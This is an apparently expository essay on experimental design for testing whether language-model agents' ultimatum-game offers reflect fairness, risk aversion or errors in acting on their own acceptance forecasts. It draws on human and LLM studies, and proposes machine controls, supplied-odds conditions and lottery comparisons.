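Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning. The two reasoning models generally stated much more accurate beliefs and showed little preference for particular letters. Claude wrote down its beliefs about the opponent as it reasoned, which may have helped it use them.

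The payoff comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini. Best-responding to its stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in 8.5 percent of games with two actions and 28.1 percent of games with three. If it put nearly all its weight on one action each time, it best-responded in about 92 percent of two-action games and 72 percent of three-action games. After the adjustment for chance used earlier for people, these rates imply that it acted on its stated beliefs in about 83 percent of decisions with two actions and 58 percent with three. It could make more errors with a menu of six offers.

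Zhang and Sarkar's results suggest that reasoning models make fewer such errors, but they prompted each model to be a rational player with the goal of maximising payoff. The results therefore don't show whether the models would do as well without that instruction. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini ignored its stated confidence when deciding whether to answer a question, so a recent model can still fail to use its own probabilities. Error rates from one model don't carry over to another, so an experimenter has to measure them for each agent tested.

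### A control with no fairness at stake

The experimenter can measure an agent's errors in a game that has the same payoff formula as the ultimatum game but no partner to treat fairly. The agent has $100 and chooses how much to give up, from the same menu of $0 to $50. A machine uses a hidden threshold to accept or reject the amount. If it accepts, the agent keeps the rest; otherwise, the agent gets nothing. The money given up disappears, so no one else gains from a larger amount. The expected payoff of giving up *x* is still *p*(*x*) × (*S* − *x*).

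The machine should accept each offer about as often as the agent expects its partner to. For agent B, the prompt could include a record of past games in which the machine accepted $10 in 60 of 100 cases, $20 in 80 and $30 in 90. The experimenter then collects choices and forecasts in separate contexts, as in the ultimatum game, and calculates the forgone payoff from the new forecasts. Stating the exact chances would make the control too easy, because the agent would no longer have to rely on its own forecast.

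Suppose B's forecasts for the machine match those for its partner. In the control, B gives up $20 in 60 percent of runs, $30 in 20 percent, and $40 and $50 in 10 percent each. It forgoes an average of $2.35, with a standard error of about 45 cents after 100 runs if the forecasts are fixed. Errors of this kind explain little of the $14.50 B forgoes by always offering half to a partner. But if B gave up $50 in 60 percent of control runs and $20 in the rest, it would forgo $8.70 with no partner involved, leaving only $5.80 for fairness to explain.

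The control would probably confirm that agent A's ultimatum result means little. If A gave up the optimal $40 in 70 percent of control runs, $50 in 20 percent and $30 in 10 percent, its errors would cost $1.30 on average, close to the $2 it forgoes by offering half in the ultimatum game. Its best-response rate would still fall from 70 percent in the control to zero in the ultimatum game. The experimenter should compare the money forgone as well as the rates, since a $2 mistake lowers the rate as much as a $14.50 one.

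The control also extends the earlier comparison from two lotteries to the whole menu. An agent that only dislikes risk should make the same choices in both games, while one that dislikes being ahead of a partner should give up less to the machine than to a partner.

The rest of the control prompt must match the ultimatum prompt. In one version of Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games, Llama 3.1 70B chose the best response 94 percent of the time, far more often than its results in the main version suggest. An error rate from a loosely similar game could therefore be badly wrong. If the ultimatum prompt doesn't tell the agent to maximise its payoff, the control prompt shouldn't either. Both should use the same temperature and allow the same space for reasoning.

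An agent may offer half because it recognises the ultimatum game, yet calculate its best offer properly when it faces an unfamiliar machine. To test for this, a second control can keep the words "proposer", "responder" and "offer" but explain that the responder is a program whose share disappears. An agent that offers half by rote may well do so here too, but concern for a partner's share would give it no reason to.

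If an agent with B's forecasts forgoes about $11 in the control and spreads its choices across the menu, it is doing no better than choosing at random. The experimenter should then draw no conclusion about fairness from its ultimatum offers and report the control result as the reason.

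## Does changing the forecast change the choice?

A match between an agent's offer and its forecasts doesn't show that the forecasts caused the offer, since the same training may have shaped both. To test whether they did, an experimenter has to change the forecasts, keep everything else the same, and see whether the offer changes.

Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014) tested this with people in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*. A random process changed the amount the second player sent back, and only the first player knew about the change. Because the change was random, it was unrelated to the first player's character, and it most plausibly affected how much they sent by changing how much they expected to get back. The effect was significant and about as large as expected from the ordinary correlation between beliefs and choices.

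The experimenter can also give the agent the probability that each offer will be accepted. The agent then doesn't have to forecast acceptance, so a mistaken forecast can't explain its offer.

### Giving people the odds

In *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2022), 634 students in China played 200 rounds of the ultimatum game as proposers against a computer that accepted each offer size with a fixed probability. Each round, the student offered the computer 50, 100, 150 or 200 of 200 points. Of these students, 425 saw the exact probabilities on screen, and the other 209 knew only that the probabilities were fixed and that higher offers were more likely to succeed. A later group of 325 students played the same game with a computer that was more likely to accept offers.

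| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Expected payoff | Chance with the lenient computer | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 66 | 74% | 111 |
| 100 | 55% | 55 | 87% | 87 |
| 150 | 70% | 35 | 95% | 47.5 |
| 200 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

An offer of 50 earns the most in both versions. Against the first computer, students who could not see the odds offered 90.8 points on average, and those who could see them offered 74.4. Seeing the odds lowered offers, but they stayed well above 50. Practice made little difference, since the average over the last 50 rounds was still 72.3. A player whose offers average 74.4 earns 5 to 11 points (8 to 16 percent) less per round than one who always offers 50, depending on how the offers are spread.

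The averages combine two kinds of player. When the odds were on the screen, 29 percent of students made offers averaging below 55, and most of them offered 50 in all 200 rounds. Only 1 percent of the students who could not see the odds averaged that low.

Fairness to the partner can't easily explain the high offers, because Qi and colleagues reminded students that the computer received no money. They also gave each student two tests to look for other explanations. One measured risk aversion with ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Students who were seriously risk-averse or chose erratically offered 79.2 points on average when they knew the odds, and the rest offered 67.4. By the formula used for agents A and B, a player prefers offering 100 to offering 50 once *r* is above about 0.45, which is a fairly ordinary level of risk aversion.

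This explanation works only if players treated each round as a separate gamble, as Qi and colleagues assume. Over 200 rounds, most of the risk averages out. Always offering 50 earns more in total than always offering 100 about 96 percent of the time, so even a cautious player who thought about the total should have offered 50.

The other test asked students to guess ten times whether a computer would show a 0 or a 1, knowing that it had a 70 percent chance of showing 1 each time. The best strategy is to guess 1 every time, but many people guess 1 only about 70 percent of the time, a mistake called probability matching. Just under half of the students always guessed 1. When the odds were on the screen, these students offered 66.9 points on average, compared with 81.3 for the others. When Qi and colleagues analysed both tests together, passing the guessing test was associated with offers 16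 points lower, and passing the risk test with offers 11 points lower.

The test results don't fully explain the offers. Men who passed both tests still offered 59.4 points on average, and women offered about nine points more than men with the same results. Students who did badly on the tests also reacted more to the previous round, and often changed their offer after a rejection, even though the odds were fixed and displayed, so a rejection gave them no new information. This makes it more plausible that the Israeli proposers who raised their offers after a rejection, without changing their stated beliefs, were also reacting to failure rather than making a new forecast.

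Students who knew the lenient computer's odds offered 62.8 points on average, about 12 fewer than those who knew the first computer's odds. This should happen if the odds guide the offer. But the two groups were recruited separately, and offering 100 instead of 50 lost 24 points a round with the lenient computer, compared with 11 with the first.

Generosity that remains once a proposer knows the true odds therefore isn't necessarily fairness.

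### The same odds with and without a partner

*Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) compared a trust game with a lottery. A player could keep $5 or pass it to a partner, for whom it became $20. The partner then either kept everything or gave $10 back. Some players knew they had a 46 percent chance of getting $10 back, and others knew they had an 80 percent chance. Every player also decided whether to bet $5 on a lottery that paid $10 with the same probability.

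A 46 percent chance of winning $10 is worth $4.60 on average, so someone who wants only money should keep the $5. In the lottery, 28.6 percent of players took the bet at 46 percent and 77.5 percent took it at 80 percent. The odds had a significantly smaller effect on whether players trusted a partner, and significantly more players took the risk with a partner than in the lottery when the odds were 46 percent. Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that people don't like to signal distrust to someone they have been paired with. Generosity could also explain this, because passing on the money gave the partner at least $10, while the lottery gave nobody else anything.

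*Distinguishing trust from risk* (Houser, Schunk and Winter, 2010) helps with this ambiguity. In its trust game, either a person or a computer decided how much to send back. One computer version involved nobody else. In the other, a person received whatever the computer did not return but had no say in the decision. Adding this passive recipient made no detectable difference to how much players sent. Among players who sent something, risk attitudes predicted the amount in the computer versions but not when a person decided. So in that experiment, it mattered who made the decision, but not whether another person stood to gain. The passive-recipient version had only 39 senders, so it could have missed a modest effect.

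### Supplying beliefs to language models

The closest experiment with a language model, in *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), uses a repeated game of hide-and-seek. Two players each choose one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if the actions match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The model played against programs that learned from its past moves. The researchers could inspect these programs, so they knew each program's prediction of the model's next move and the probability that the program would choose each action.

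The researchers showed GPT-5.4 recorded games and asked it to predict the opponent's move and choose its own. The prompt included either GPT-5.4's own earlier estimate of what the opponent expected it to do or the opponent's true expectation. The model chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7 percent) when given its own estimate and in 52 of 54 (96.3 percent) when given the true expectation. Its average loss from choosing the worse action was about 0.19 points per round lower with the true expectation, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.27.

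Another version gave the model expectations taken from other games. GPT-5.4 then lost about 0.30 points more per round than with the true expectations, and about 0.11 more than with its own estimates. The content of the belief changed the choice, because a wrong number should have worked as well as a right one if the extra number had only encouraged the model to think harder.

All 54 decisions came from six games, one for each combination of role and opponent, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger experiment. The supplied expectation is also only roughly equivalent to an acceptance probability, because the model still had to work out what an opponent with that expectation would do. Xie and colleagues separately supplied the true probability of the opponent's move, which is closer to an acceptance probability, and this reduced the loss by about 0.11 points compared with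 the model's own forecast.

Asking GPT-5.4 to report more beliefs did not reliably make its forecasts more accurate. In 24 other games, the researchers asked it for either just the probability of the opponent's move or both that probability and the opponent's expectation. The average squared error of the forecasts was 0.064 with one report and 0.059 with two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's reports of the opponent's expectation were less accurate than a constant guess of 50 percent.

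GPT-5.4 seems to have had more trouble forming forecasts than using them. In each of three versions of a separate pilot, all 54 of its choices were best responses to the forecast it had just stated. The pilot was a much easier test than the ultimatum game, since the model wrote the forecast and the choice in the same answer and had only two actions to compare.

A choice that changes with a belief isn't necessarily a best response to it. Xie and colleagues gave true and mismatched expectations to a smaller model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on the game. The two sets led to different actions in 62 of 600 decisions, but the model chose the best action equally often with both. The experimenter therefore needs to predict which way the offer should move, and by how much.

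### Models that don't follow the beliefs they are shown

Some models don't follow even their own beliefs when the prompt repeats them. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* asked three models to state how traits such as age or openness would affect the amount a person sends in the trust game, and then to play as people with those traits. It then compared each model's predicted ranking with the ranking in its play, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship.

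| What the prompt included | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own beliefs | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered beliefs | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered beliefs | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

When the models were shown their own beliefs, both Llama models' play moved closer to those beliefs, but Gemma's play was no longer related to its beliefs. When the researchers imposed different beliefs, no model followed them closely. The slightly altered rankings had a correlation of 0.80 with the originals, so the sharp drop for Llama 3.1 8B is surprising. Each trait has only a few levels to rank, so one or two swaps can change a correlation a great deal, and the individual figures are not precise.

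These beliefs concern the player's own behaviour, so a prompt that includes them is close to an instruction about how to play. The result is still a reason for caution in the ultimatum test, where an agent that keeps offering half after the experimenter supplies new acceptance probabilities may have ignored them.

Training can make a model depend more on what it believes about its partner. *EpiAgent* (Jin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to guess its opponent's type and then act on the guess. In a price-haggling game, the opponent could be patient, balanced or in a hurry to agree. In five rounds of Kuhn poker, the opponent had one of four betting styles. After training, the researchers replaced the model's guess with a random type or with the true one.

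| Game and role | Reward with a random type | With the model's own guess | With the true type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, buyer | 0.009 | 0.160 | 0.197 |
| Bargaining, seller | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.506 |
| Poker, second to act | 0.049 | 0.181 | 0.232 |
| Poker, first to act | 0.091 | 0.172 | 0.195 |

The reward rose with the quality of the belief in every row, although the random type was correct a third of the time in bargaining and a quarter of the time in poker. Some of the gains were small: for the first player in poker, the true type added 0.023, while the model's reward with its own guesses had a standard deviation of 0.090. The model was the same throughout, so the differences between columns came from the supplied belief. But Jin and colleagues had trained this model to act on such beliefs, and an ordinary model may not act on them.

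### A design with three conditions

The same approach can be applied to the ultimatum game. The agent divides $100 using the same six-offer menu as before, and the experimenter assigns each run at random to one of three conditions:

- **Own forecast.** The agent makes an offer without any information about acceptance rates, and states its forecasts in separate contexts.
- **Supplied schedule.** The prompt gives the chance that the partner will accept each offer, and low offers usually succeed.
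- **Lottery.** The agent chooses between six gambles with the same odds and payoffs as the supplied schedule. The prompt doesn't mention a partner, an offer or a split.

One possible schedule is:

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $20.00 |
| $10 | 85% | $76.50 |
| $20 | 92% | $73.60 |
| $30 | 95% | $66.50 |
| $40 | 97% | $58.20 |
| $50 | 99% | $49.50 |

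The experimenter can make these odds true. Fetchenhauer and Dunning collected partners' decisions in advance, then sorted the partners into two groups, one in which 80 percent had returned money and one in which 46 percent had. They could then tell each player the true chance that their partner had returned money. For the schedule above, the experimenter could assemble 100 responders, of whom 20 accept any offer, 65 accept nothing below $10, and so on, and draw the agent's partner from this group. The responders can be people or other models.

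Agent A is a good candidate for this design because its original result was too close to interpret. Under the supplied schedule, an even split costs it $27 instead of $2. To explain that offer, *r* would have to be about 0.89 instead of 0.22, or β about 0.45 instead of 0.12.

The next table shows the predicted offers for an agent with A's forecasts under different motives. In the lottery column, "$10" means the gamble that matches a $10 offer, an 85 percent chance of $90.

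| What drives the agent | Own forecast | Supplied schedule | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff-seeking | $40 | $10 | $10 |
| Risk aversion (*r* = 0.5) | $50 | $20 | $20 |
| Weak intrinsic fairness (β = 0.3) | $50 | $20 | $10 |
| Strong intrinsic fairness (β = 0.6) | $50 | $50 | $10 |
| A habit of splitting evenly with a partner | $50 | $50 | $10 |
| A habit of choosing $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |

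All but one of these agents offer half in the first condition. If an agent's offer drops sharply when it sees the schedule, it had been offering more because it feared rejection. The lottery then helps show whether the agent also disliked risk or cared a little about its partner. If the agent still offers a partner $50 but picks the $10 gamble in the lottery, neither fear of rejection nor risk aversion can explain the even split.

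The experimenter shouldn't conclude much from whether an agent chooses $10 or $20, because a payoff-seeking agent loses only $2.90 by choosing $20 and might do so by mistake. It is safer to compare the distribution of choices in the supplied and lottery conditions, which involve the same calculation. The lottery states exact odds to keep the calculation the same, whereas the earlier control with a machine left the agent to estimate them.

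Strong fairness and a habit of splitting evenly predict the same choices in all three conditions. To separate them, the experimenter can triple whatever the responder receives while keeping the acceptance probabilities the same. An offer of $20 then leaves the proposer with $80 and the responder with $60, which is as close to equal as the menu allows without putting the proposer behind. A strongly fair agent should offer $20, because an offer of $50 would give the responder $150, while an agent that splits evenly out of habit will still offer $50.

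The predictions also assume that the agent believes the schedule. A risk-averse agent that distrusts it and relies on A's original forecasts will keep offering $50, and will look strongly fair. To check for this, the experimenter can show the agent the schedule in separate contexts and ask how likely this partner is to accept each offer. If the agent's answers differ from the schedule, the experimenter can't interpret its offers in that condition.

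### Could the numbers be a hint?

A prompt that lists acceptance rates may suggest that the experimenter wants the agent to calculate the most profitable offer. An agent that cares about fairness might then offer $10 because that seems expected, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that its earlier even splits were strategic. Thinking about probabilities may alone have a similar effect. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, students who knew the odds offered about four points less if they had taken the guessing test before the ultimatum game. The evidence for this was weak with the first computer and stronger with the lenient one.

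This objection matters only if the agent lowers its offer after seeing the schedule, a result that would need more checking. If the agent still offers half, it does so despite any hint to change its offer, so the result is stronger evidence against pure payoff-seeking.

One check is to show the agent its own average forecasts in the same format as the schedule. These numbers give the agent no new information, so if they lower the offer as much as the schedule does, the format explains the drop. A payoff-seeking agent with A's forecasts should offer $40 when it sees its own numbers and $10 when it sees the schedule. Because the format is the same, the difference between the two offers measures the effect of the odds.

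A fair-minded agent that takes any table of odds as a request to maximise its payoff would also pass this check, because it too would offer $40 and then $10. To estimate how strongly the agent responds to such requests, the experimenter can make them explicit by adding to some prompts that the researchers expect lower offers after agents see the rates, and to others that they expect offers to stay the same. If these statements change the average offer by only $3, an unstated hint probably can't explain a fall of $40. If they change it by $30, the experimenter can't draw a conclusion from the fall.

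The schedule might also change the agent's idea of what is fair. If 85 percent of responders accept $10, the agent may infer that they consider $10 reasonable, and offer less without becoming more selfish. Houser and colleagues' passive recipient can help avoid this problem. A computer accepts or rejects the offer with the scheduled probabilities, and a person who has no say in the decision receives the responder's share. The agent then can't infer from the acceptance rates what people find acceptable. If the agent offers $10 to a responder who decides but $50 to a passive recipient, the schedule probably lowered its offer by changing its view of what the responder considers fair.
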